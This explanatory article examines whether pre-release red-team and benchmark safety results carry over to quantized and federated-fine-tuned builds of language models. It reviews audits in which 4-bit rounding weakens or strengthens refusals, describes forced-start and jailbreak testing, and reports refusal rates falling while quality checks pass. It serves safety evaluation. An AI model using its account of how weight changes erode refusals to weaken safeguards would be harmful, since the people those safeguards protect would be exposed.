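# Do red-team and safety test results still hold after a model is quantized or trained further by federated learning?

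## What does a safety test cover, and what happens to a model afterwards?

Before a company releases a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it usually tests the model for harmful behaviour, such as explaining how to build a weapon or handing over someone's private records. Testers examine one version of the model, and a vendor often changes it afterwards, for example by shrinking it to fit cheaper hardware or training it further on data that its customers hold. Customers then receive the changed model with a test report from before the change.

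### Weights, checkpoints and builds

A language model is a network of simple processing nodes, and the strengths of the connections between them are called weights. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly, first on vast amounts of general text and then, in a stage called fine-tuning, on smaller sets of examples that fit the model to a purpose (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Models typically learn to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same billions of weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, so changing the weights can affect any of them.

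A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in training. A build is one exact deployable form of a model, consisting of its weights at a stated precision and in a stated file format, along with any adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra trainable weights that changes how a model behaves while the main weights stay fixed. One checkpoint can produce many builds, and a vendor may sell them all under one product name.

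### From finished checkpoint to hospital ward

In a hypothetical case, a vendor sells hospitals an assistant that summarises patient records and answers nurses' questions about medication. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of safety testing at Microsoft, points out that the same model poses much greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

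The vendor downloads a model with eight billion weights, fine-tunes it on medical text and saves the finished checkpoint at 16 bits per weight. Call this build A. The vendor's safety team spends three weeks testing it. (Some vendors do less. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations that pick up already fine-tuned models from public hubs and may never repeat the original safety training.)

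The next step is quantization, which rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only a little over 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the assistant fits on one modest graphics card in each hospital's server room. Quantization is common because of these savings. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, reports that almost every language model with a broad audience is quantized and that the quantized model usually inherits the safety evaluation of the full-precision version. *Q-realign* (2026) calls quantization "an almost inevitable step" in deployment.

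Our vendor checks that the 4-bit build still writes good summaries but doesn't repeat the safety tests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) describes many similar deployment pipelines, in which teams check usefulness first and may cut back or postpone safety testing if the model passes. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that engineers typically evaluate efficiency and security separately.

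Twenty hospitals now want the assistant to learn their abbreviations and note-taking style, but none of them may give patient records to the vendor. Federated training lets the assistant learn from the records without moving them. Each hospital (a "client") trains a copy of an adapter on its own records and sends only the resulting update to the vendor's server. The server combines the updates, in the simplest case by averaging them, and sends the new shared adapter back to the hospitals. This cycle is called a federated round, and the vendor runs forty. Because the records stay at the hospitals, nobody at the vendor has read the text used to train the adapter.

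Finally, the vendor merges the adapter into the main weights. The merged weights are back at 16 bits, so the vendor quantizes them a second time, now in a file format that also runs on ward tablets. The result is build B. The vendor adds standing instructions, a filter on certain outputs and a chat window to make the product that nurses use.

| Step | What changes | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|
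| Finished checkpoint, 16-bit (build A) | Starting point | Red team and benchmark |
| First quantization, to 4 bits | Rounding of every weight | None; quality check only |
| Adapter from forty federated rounds | New weights, from records the vendor cannot read | None; quality check only |
| Merger and second quantization (build B) | Adapter absorbed into the main weights, then rounding again | None |
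| Served product | Instructions, filter and interface | None |

All the safety testing took place in the top row.

### What a red team leaves behind

Red teaming is a deliberate search for failures. People write attacks by hand, programs generate them in bulk, and teams often combine the two. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes testers writing a first set of prompts that software then uses to generate more. These testers commonly record the prompt and the response, the type of harm, a risk level and the reasoning behind that level. A red team therefore delivers a list of the failures it found. Suppose the list for build A has eleven entries, and in one of them a user poses as a ward manager and obtains a record from a different ward.

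Such a list contains no frequencies. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that when a prompt draws out a harmful answer, the testers may not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to succeed again, because a language model's output varies from one run to the next.

The gaps in the list also depend partly on who searched and for how long. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there, and harder areas may have gone entirely untested. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only half of the exercises, so outsiders who read that a model was red-teamed often cannot tell what the team tried.

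The first question Feffer and colleagues suggest asking about any red-team exercise is which version of the model the team tested, including fine-tuning details. Ahmad and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing that version. A snapshot from before release with only some safeguards in place does not represent the safety of the product, and even one with all its safeguards might not fully represent it. Tests of the live product do, but by then the public is already using it.

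### What a benchmark leaves behind

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers, and it produces a rate. Safety benchmarks mostly report one of these:

- Refusal rate: the share of harmful requests that the model declines.
- Attack success rate: the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful answer. It need not be the mirror image of the refusal rate, since a rambling reply with nothing usable in it counts as neither a refusal nor a success.
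- Over-refusal: refusal of harmless requests. A nurse who asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller needs an answer.

A safety test has to measure over-refusal, because a model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless on a hospital ward. XSTest, a common test, includes 250 safe prompts written to measure over-refusal.

Benchmarks are easy to repeat and make it easy to compare models, which red teaming does badly. But they can only measure harms that somebody has already thought to write prompts for, so red teaming is worth doing to find others. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly notes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources but cannot meet every objective.

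An attack success rate depends on how the test was run as well as on the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rate varies with the prompts, the settings of the system under test, the judge (a person or a program) that decides what counts as success, and how the tester adds up the results. A tester who tries each request once will get a different figure from one who tries it fifty times and keeps the worst answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues liken comparing the two figures to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

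Every rate also has an error margin, and for rare harms the margin matters more than the rate. Say the vendor runs 520 harmful prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely cited set) on build A and gets no harmful answers. If each prompt independently has a chance *p* of producing a harmful answer, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^520. The largest *p* that gives this result at least 5 percent of the time is 0.57 percent. Zero harms in 520 prompts therefore establishes, with 95 percent confidence, a true rate below roughly one in 174, as Kaur (2026) states in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would still give none in 59 percent of such tests.

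Real prompt sets do worse than this because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates. Under Kaur's correction, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones if they come in families of ten related prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family.

A clean run is still useful, but Kaur argues that how useful depends on how common the harm is. If the choice is between a harm rate of 1 percent and one of 0.5 percent, a clean run over 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the factor is about 1.3, which is very weak evidence.

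Published results can be hard to interpret. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2 percent, with an interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt and counted prompts rather than responses, so readers can't calculate from the card how often a single response, which is what a user receives, would be harmful.

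### Build A's results and build B

The vendor tested build A, but the nurses use build B. What can the hospital conclude about build B from the eleven failures and the clean run over 520 prompts?

Performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how a system behaves in the world, even when the model has not changed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". A hospital faces this gap with any model, and the difference between build A and build B adds to it.

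At best, the result carries over, meaning that build B would score within a stated margin of build A on the same test. Somebody has to set that margin beforehand, or the vendor can call any difference small after seeing the results. Suppose the hospital will tolerate a rise of one percentage point in harmful answers. The result carries over if build B's true rate is half a point above build A's, but not if it is four points above. Telling these cases apart requires not only build A's score but also measurements on build B or a solid record of what the same changes do to very similar models.

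Without such measurements, build A's result may still be weak evidence about build B. Build B is made from build A and will behave like it in most respects, so a low rate of harmful answers in build A makes a low rate in build B more likely than if nobody had tested either. How much more likely depends on how often rounding and further training weaken refusals. A hospital might reasonably use this evidence to decide where to begin testing build B, but it would be a poor reason to skip the testing.

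In the worst case, build A's result shows almost nothing about build B, because the change altered the behaviour that was tested. Further training is the obvious way this could happen. *Q-realign* warns that training data can contain unsafe material that is hard to spot, so even well-meaning developers may end up with a less safe model after fine-tuning. In the hospital example, the vendor could not have looked for such material.

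Test results can hold for a changed build on one measure but not on another. The model might still refuse weapons questions as reliably as before, but wrongly refuse twice as many dosage questions. A vendor who reports only the refusal rate for weapons questions will miss that increase.

The red team's list needs separate treatment, because finding a failure in build A supports different conclusions about build B than finding none. The vendor should test build B for each of the eleven failures found in build A, since the changes may have removed the failure or made it worse, and replaying eleven conversations takes little time. The vendor should replay each conversation several times, given how much outputs vary, and also try rewording it, because a build that handles the original wording safely may fail on a slightly different one.

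Build B may have a failure that the team did not find in build A. The team may have missed it in build A, or the rounding and the forty rounds of training may have created it. Kaur points out that even for a single model, a reproduced failure shows that the model can produce the output, but no number of clean trials shows that it cannot. *Reality Check* (2025) suggests repeating red-team rounds over time to see whether updates have introduced new weaknesses or undone old fixes.

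Rerunning the old benchmark may not reveal the damage. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists quantization among the reasons a model may reach users degraded, and says the effects can be hard to detect from aggregate results alone. The guidance mainly concerns capability tests, but safety tests have the same problem. If the modified model refuses ten requests that the original answered, and answers ten that the original refused, the refusal rate stays the same.

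## How can rounding a model's weights change what it refuses?

Quantization changes almost every weight in a model slightly. It doesn't target refusals, so any change in what the model refuses is a side effect of the rounding. The size and direction of that change depend on where the rounding errors fall and how firmly the model refused before quantization.

### Rounding to sixteen levels

Four bits can encode only 16 different values. Quantization software splits each layer's weights into groups, often of 32 or 64, and gives each group its own 16 levels. In the simplest scheme the levels are evenly spaced between the group's smallest weight, *min*, and its largest, *max*. For each weight *w* the software calculates:

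- gap = (*max* − *min*) / 15
- *q* = (*w* − *min*) / gap, rounded to the nearest whole number
- rounded weight = *min* + *q* × gap

If the weights in a group run from −0.75 to 0.75, the gap between levels is 1.5 / 15 = 0.1, so the levels are −0.75, −0.65, −0.55, up to 0.75. A weight of 0.52 is (0.52 + 0.75) / 0.1 = 12.7 gaps above the lowest level, which rounds to 13. The file stores 13, and the model calculates with −0.75 + 13 × 0.1 = 0.55, an error of 0.03. Rounding can move a weight in this group by at most 0.05. With 8 bits there would be 256 levels, and the maximum error would be about 0.003.

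The file also has to store each group's minimum and gap. At 16 bits each, these add half a bit per weight in groups of 64, so a "4-bit" build takes 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32, it takes 5 bits. Smaller groups can be worth the extra space because one unusually large weight spreads out the levels for its whole group. If the largest weight in the example were 3.00, the gap would be 0.25 and rounding could move weights by up to 0.125.

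Each node in the network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. The rounding errors add up too, each multiplied by its input. Many cancel out because rounding raises some weights and lowers others. The remaining error passes to the next layer, which has rounding errors of its own, and eventually reaches the scores that determine the model's next word.

### How the methods differ

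The procedure above, called round-to-nearest, treats every weight in a group alike, even though an error changes the output more when the weight usually multiplies a large input.

Some other methods estimate this damage from calibration data, a small sample of text that the software runs through the original model to see what inputs each layer receives. For example, Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used 128 passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) each.

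AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) uses the sample to find inputs that tend to be large. Before rounding, it scales up the weights that multiply those inputs and scales the inputs down to match, so the product stays the same. Doubling a weight halves the largest possible rounding error relative to the weight, if the gap between levels doesn't grow.

GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors so far. Suppose two weights, 0.52 and 0.31, always receive the same input, and the levels are those in the example. Round-to-nearest turns them into 0.55 and 0.35, so their sum rises from 0.83 to 0.90. GPTQ rounds 0.52 up to 0.55, lowers the other weight from 0.31 to 0.28 to compensate, and then rounds that to 0.25. The sum is now 0.80, closer to the original, even though the second weight has moved further than under round-to-nearest.

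GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers. The format's "k-quants" round the weights in small blocks and save more space by also rounding the blocks' scales and minimums. The popular Q4_K_M variant keeps some of the more sensitive parts of the model at about 6 bits. Calibration data is optional.

These are all forms of post-training quantization, which starts from a finished model. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training, so that the model learns weights that still work once rounded. Because this trains the model further, the text it trains on can also change its behaviour, apart from any effect of the rounding.

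If the calibration sample is ordinary prose with no harmful requests, AWQ and GPTQ will protect the weights that matter most for ordinary prose, which may not be the ones that matter most for refusals.

### Equal bits, different errors

Two builds with the same number of bits per weight can therefore depart from the original in quite different ways. Kaya compared round-to-nearest and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B, a chat model with about three billion weights, both at 4.5 bits per weight. In a typical layer, the round-to-nearest error was 9.3 percent of the size of the weights and the GPTQ error was 11.1 percent. The two errors had a cosine similarity of only 0.32, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

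The choice of method also affects how many decisions change. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score answers so that a developer can pick or train on the better one. They applied four 4-bit methods to each of six models and counted how often the preferred answer changed across 2,985 pairs. In a Llama model with one billion weights, NF4 changed 4.0 percent of decisions and GPTQ changed 9.2 percent. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, GPTQ changed 7.7 percent and round-to-nearest changed 12.3 percent. The ranking of the methods varied between models.

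*Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that different quantization methods mostly do badly on the same texts. It compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found an average correlation of 0.82 between the sizes of their errors on each text. But even if two methods both cause large errors on the same jailbreak prompt (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), one could make the model more likely to refuse it and the other less likely.

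### Near ties and first words

A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each position. The margin is the difference between the two highest scores. Suppose that after a request for a poison recipe, the word "I" (as in "I can't help with that") scores 12.0 and "Sure" scores 11.6, a margin of 0.4. If rounding lowers the score for "I" by 0.3 and raises the score for "Sure" by 0.2, "Sure" now scores higher by 0.1. If rounding raises both scores by 0.5, the margin stays at 0.4 and "I" still scores higher.

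*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) proves that rounding can change the top token only if the error it adds to the difference between two scores is at least as large as the margin. In Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, one 4-bit format changed the top token at 8 to 13 percent of positions, depending on the text.

Most of these changes probably do little harm, since the new token may just be another way to say the same thing. Changes at the start of a reply matter more because each new token depends on the tokens before it. A reply that opens with "Sure", for example, tends to go on to help. Qi and colleagues (2025), cited by Kaya, found that refusal depends largely on the first few tokens. Changing one of them can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, or the reverse.

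How many decisions change depends on how many had small margins to begin with, and researchers differ in how they describe the effect of rounding on margins. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, argue that quantization mostly shrinks them. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarizes their account as a formula in which a margin *m* becomes roughly *c* × *m* + *b*, with *c* usually below one. Shrinkage alone would never change a decision, because a positive number multiplied by 0.8 is still positive. Flips come from the constant *b* and from scatter around the line. With *c* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.3, for example, a margin of 5 becomes 3.7 and the decision stays the same, but a margin of 0.3 becomes −0.06 and the decision flips. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, report that when Wu and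 colleagues used this formula to predict how many decisions would flip in 16 models, the median error was 1.0 percentage point.

Shewale and colleagues treat rounding as random noise added to the margin. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the chance of a flip is Φ(−|*m*|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50 percent for an exact tie, 16 percent for a margin of one σ and 2 percent for a margin of two. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30 reward-model settings they tried, but it correctly predicted that flips would be concentrated at small margins. Between 89 and 100 percent of flips had margins below two σ.

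*Sirius-Tiamat* tested a small model that picks one option from a list. Rounding lowered its margins by a roughly constant amount, with more scatter at lower precision, so the effect was neither shrinkage nor pure noise. The form of the damage seems to vary between models, but in all of these studies most flips occurred where margins were small.

As a result, the same build can look stable on one set of prompts and unstable on another. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, 4-bit rounding changed 4.3 percent of decisions on prompts that resembled the model's training data, where only 4 percent of margins were below one. It changed 21.4 percent of decisions on questions from public benchmarks, where 59 percent of margins were below one.

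Kaya describes a comparison by Razan and Shivam (2026) in which the refusals that broke under 4-bit rounding were those where the original model had been closest to complying. Any well-trained chat model is probably far from complying with a blunt request for a bomb recipe, but jailbreak prompts are designed to bring it close. A benchmark made up of blunt requests could therefore miss most of the change in refusals.

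### Three chat models at 8 and 4 bits

Kaya tested whether quantization shifts refusals in three chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The 16-bit original and the quantized build of each model answered the same prompts. The models always chose the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the originals gave identical replies when Kaya ran them again.

There were two main tests. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and had to continue a compliant reply from its first eight tokens, which came from a copy of the same model with its refusals disabled. This test is sensitive because it skips the point at which models usually refuse. In the free start, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

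The 8-bit builds, which served as a baseline, were nearly identical to the originals on a standard quality measure, the probability that a build assigns to the original's own replies to harmless prompts. But in the forced start, only 8, 35 and 7 percent of the three builds' replies matched the original's token for token. The judge's label changed on 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 percent of prompts.

Churn is the share of prompts whose label differs between two builds. With churn of 10 percent, nearly as many labels changed in one direction as in the other, so the rate of harmful replies moved by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points in the three models. None of these shifts was statistically significant. Kaya attributes the churn to replies near the boundary between complying and refusing, where a tiny disturbance changes an early token and, with it, the rest of the reply.

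At 4 bits churn roughly doubled, to 18.0, 18.5 and 8.0 percent. But random sampling can cause as much churn as quantization. When Kaya ran the original models with random sampling, which deployed chatbots usually use, two runs of the same weights differed on 15.1 percent of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. A changed answer to one prompt is therefore poor evidence that quantization has weakened a model's refusals. A shift in the overall refusal rate, which two of the three models had, is better evidence.

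In the forced start, the share of Qwen2.5-3B's replies that the judge rated harmful rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent, an increase of 6.2 points (95 percent interval 2.8 to 9.8). Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which build had written which reply. Based on these labels, the rise was 19.4 points, with a wide interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

The two estimates differ mainly because they treat unfinished replies differently. Kaya stopped each reply after 128 tokens, and 85 percent of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B replies reached that limit. Many opened with something like a refusal, then started to comply and were cut off. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it already contained the harmful content, whereas Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. Both sets of labels support a rise in harmful replies, but its size is uncertain.

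Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction, and only in the free start. The original complied with 45.0 percent of the jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit build with 34.8 percent, a drop of 10.3 percentage points (calculated from the unrounded percentages). The 8-bit build showed no significant change.

The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer harmful requests, but it also refused more harmless ones written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2 percent compared with 9.5 percent before quantization. Its over-refusal rate on the plainly worded safe requests in XSTest barely changed. Quantization seems to have made the model more likely to refuse jailbreak-like wording, whether or not the request was harmful, so the fall in compliance does not by itself show that the model became safer. Kaya did not plan the comparison on harmless jailbreak-style prompts in advance or correct it for multiple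 testing, so it is weaker evidence than the fall in compliance.

Qwen3-4B had no significant shift in either test. On an earlier set of 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit build had complied 10 percentage points more often than the original model, but on the 400 new prompts the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction.

### Is it the amount of error or the pattern?

One explanation for these shifts is that any disturbance of a model's weights damages its refusals. The damage would then depend on the amount of error, regardless of its pattern. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that random noise in the weights can substantially weaken safety behaviour, though the study did not match the noise to the error of a particular quantization method.

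Kaya tested this by building versions of the two affected models with artificial errors. First Kaya calculated the real rounding error for every weight, which is the rounded value minus the original. Adding these errors back to the 16-bit weights reproduced both shifts, so the method worked. Kaya then changed the errors in four ways:

- Shuffled: the same errors, moved to different weights within each group of 64.
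- Random: noise of the same overall size as the real errors.
- Mirrored: every error reversed, so that a weight which had gone up by 0.03 went down by 0.03.
- Scaled: every error halved or doubled.

| Errors added to the original | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | −1.8 to +2.7 | −7.3 to −1.0 |
| Random (three builds) | −2.5 to +2.0 | +0.3 to +6.5 |
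| Average of these six builds | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The figures are changes in harmful or compliant replies compared with the original, in percentage points.

The shuffled and random builds had errors just as large as the real one's, but on average they barely moved, so the amount of error alone doesn't explain the real build's shift. Reversing the errors reversed the direction of both estimates, and larger errors gave larger shifts. We would expect this pattern if each weight's error pushes the rate slightly up or down and the pushes add together. Reversing every error would then reverse the total, and shuffling the errors would leave pushes that tend to cancel.

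The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. All three shuffled Llama builds complied less often than the original, and their average shift was almost half that of the real builds. Some of Llama's shift may therefore be a general response to errors of that kind. The mirrored results were not statistically significant on their own in either model, although both differed clearly from the real builds. Six shuffled and random builds per model give only a rough idea of what other errors of the same size would do.

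Other quantization methods provide a further check, since each produces its own pattern of real errors. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0, not significant). The Q4_K_M builds had no significant shift in either model. Q4_K_M's extra bits don't explain this, because a round-to-nearest build of Qwen2.5-3B in groups of 32 also took 5 bits per weight and became 4.1 points more harmful. Kaya suggests that audits of quantized models may disagree, even about the same model, because each build has its own rounding error.

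### Warning signs that failed

Kaya's results suggest that vendors can't rely on a simple quality check to spot an affected build. Llama-3.2-3B lost the least quality of the three models at 4 bits but had the largest shift in the free start. A 4-bit format called MXFP4 reduced Qwen2.5-3B's quality more than the default format did, but left its forced-start results almost unchanged. The clearest case is the Llama build with half-size errors, whose compliance rate on jailbreak prompts was already 5.8 points lower even though its loss of quality was probably too small for such a check to detect.

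Rounding may also change refusals by shifting the model's internal state. Earlier research found that refusal in chat models depends heavily on a single direction in the numbers that pass between layers, and that pushing those numbers one way or the other along it makes refusal more or less likely. Kaya found that the real rounding errors moved both models along this direction as expected, towards compliance in Qwen2.5-3B and towards refusal in Llama-3.2-3B. But several builds whose behaviour hadn't changed moved about as far along it.

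In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) propose a different internal measure, based on signs that the model has recognised danger just before it starts its reply. They note that a model can recognise danger and still give a harmful answer. Such a measure might help explain a shift in refusals, but a tester would still have to read the replies.

### How far these results reach

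The three models Kaya tested are all small, and rounding may change the behavior of larger models less. In the reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, rounding to NF4 changed 6.8 percent of decisions at 0.6 billion weights but 1.2 percent at eight billion, because the larger models gave nearly equal scores to fewer pairs of answers. Reward models choose between answers and do not refuse requests, so this result is only weak evidence about chat models.

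The study is also limited by its use of greedy decoding, since most deployed chatbots choose their words partly at random. Another weakness is that Kaya was the only human labeller and labelled only forced-start replies, so the Llama result depends on automated judges. The main judge missed many harmful forced-start replies, flagging 21 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful when the hand labels implied 38 percent. However, a second automated judge agreed on the direction of both shifts. The study did not cover quantization-aware training or GGUF builds made with calibration data.

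These limits make the exact figures a poor guide to other models. They matter less for the conclusion that 4-bit builds can shift in either direction, because two clear examples, one in each direction, are enough to show that.

Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, since none of the 8-bit builds had a significant shift after correction for multiple tests. For the hospital assistant in the earlier example, an 8-bit build would need about 8.5 gigabytes instead of 4.5, which the server room could probably manage but a ward tablet might not. If the vendor needs 4 bits for the tablets, Kaya advises testing that particular build against its original. Testing the server room's 4-bit build would not be enough, because the tablets use a different file format and so have different rounding errors.

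## How far do safety results move after quantization?

At 8 bits, most published audits find safety scores close to the original model's. At 4 bits, the results range from no measurable change to the loss of most refusals. Below about 3 bits, large losses are common.

The audits differ in what they compare. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared quantization methods to find the safest. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also varied the text that some methods use during quantization. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) varied both quantization and the randomness of replies, while *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) covered a wide range of tests on one small model. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under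 Quantization* (Sahil Kadadekar) examined whether good quality scores justify skipping safety tests. Two audits concern social bias. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) counted how many individual answers changed, and *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) studied open-ended writing about stereotypes.

| Audit | Models | Formats | Tests | Main result |
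|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharinaev and colleagues | 66 quantized variants | Six methods, including 4-bit and 2-bit builds | Safety and reliability benchmarks, some with human raters | No method was consistently safest |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B | Four methods at 8 and 4 bits | Harmful requests | Attack success rose with every method |
| Prasad and Pal | Nine models from six families | GPTQ at 8 bits, AWQ at 4 bits | About 322,000 replies, six AI judges | At 4 bits, attack success was unchanged or lower in seven of nine |
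| Kadadekar | Six models, up to 7 billion weights | GGUF from 8 to 2 bits; AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits | Refusal, truthfulness, bias, jailbreaks and quality | In ten builds, quality held while refusals fell by 11 to 68 points |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, with a smaller check on Qwen3-1.7B | One 8-bit and two 4-bit formats | Ten benchmarks in the main tests | Deception rose by 11 points; truthfulness barely moved |
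| Hua and colleagues | Ten models, 0.5 to 14 billion weights | One 8-bit and four 4-bit methods | 13 bias datasets | Up to 21 percent of responses flipped while averages stayed level |
| Ferrara | Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and a 1-bit model | GGUF from 8.5 to 2.2 bits | Open-ended writing, plus short safety checks | Little change down to 4 bits, large losses at 2.8 bits and below |

### Audits that found little change

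Prasad and Pal tested nine chat models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, in six steps from 0 to 1. This gave 161 combinations with about 2,000 replies each. At 4 bits, attack success stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. It had the weakest refusals to begin with.

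Temperature disrupted safety results more than quantization did. At the highest setting, the study's measure of changed decisions reached 53 percent in vulnerable models, although average attack success often changed only modestly. Combining quantization with high temperature did not systematically worsen the effect of either. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit builds can be reasonable for models with strong refusals, but that a safety claim at high temperature should be based on several replies to each prompt.

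A fall in attack success can also come with more refusals of harmless requests, as in Kaya's 4-bit Llama build.

Kharinaev and colleagues also found a 4-bit build whose safety hardly changed. In an early version of the study, which covered Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, five linguists rated answers to 1,067 questions. They judged 7.4 percent of the original Llama model's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8 percent for a 4-bit build made with QUIK, a method that leaves some important weights unrounded. In a 2-bit build made with another method, QuIP#, unsafe answers rose to 13.5 percent, and the share of gibberish or repetition rose from 0.7 to 6.3 percent.

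In an AI judge's ratings, QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral, where it lowered the share of safe answers from 84.8 to 76.4 percent. AWQ lowered the share by only 1.7 points for Mistral but by 3.6 for Llama. The judge's ratings matched the linguists' on 92 percent of answers. The later version of the study, with 66 variants, again found no method that was safest across models, precisions and benchmarks.

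### Builds that kept their quality and lost their refusals

Kadadekar's study has 51 rows, each a model in a particular format. Six are baselines and 45 are quantized builds. Each build was given the same tests of quality, refusal, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. The quality tests included BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference answer.

Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while its quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points. Nine builds met this definition. A 2-bit Mistral build narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

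| Format | Quantized builds | Quality held, refusals fell (including the near miss) | Largest change in refusal rate, by AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Safety results changed little at Q5_K_M and above. Q4_K_M looks just as stable in the table, but one of its six builds failed Kadadekar's combined safety check. Kadadekar therefore treats Q5_K_M as the lowest format that did well throughout, but recommends a review even for Q5_K_M builds.

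Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are among the ten. The refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model, fell 61.8 points with AWQ and 68.2 with GPTQ, and that of Microsoft's Phi-2 fell 55.5 with GPTQ. Llama-3.2-3B lost 21 to 23 points and Mistral-7B lost 12 to 16. Two builds of a small Qwen model lost quality as well as safety, so a quality check would have caught them.

To check the labels, Kadadekar had a second AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9 percent of them, and none of the ten builds changed category. The exact size of the losses is less certain, because the ten cases rest on a different refusal score from the one in the table's last column. For example, the Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B lost 13.6 points on the score used for the ten cases, but no Q3_K_S build moved by more than 8.2 points on the score in the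 table.

Some of the worst builds may have been broken. Llama-3.2-1B's BERTScore rose by more than 8 points after 4-bit quantization, and there is no obvious reason why rounding would make a model write better. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which has the same figures, attributes the rise to degenerate, repetitive text that scored well. Kaya also found a broken GPTQ build and excluded it. Builds like these are poor evidence of how careful 4-bit quantization affects refusals, but they do show that damaged builds can score higher than the original on quality checks.

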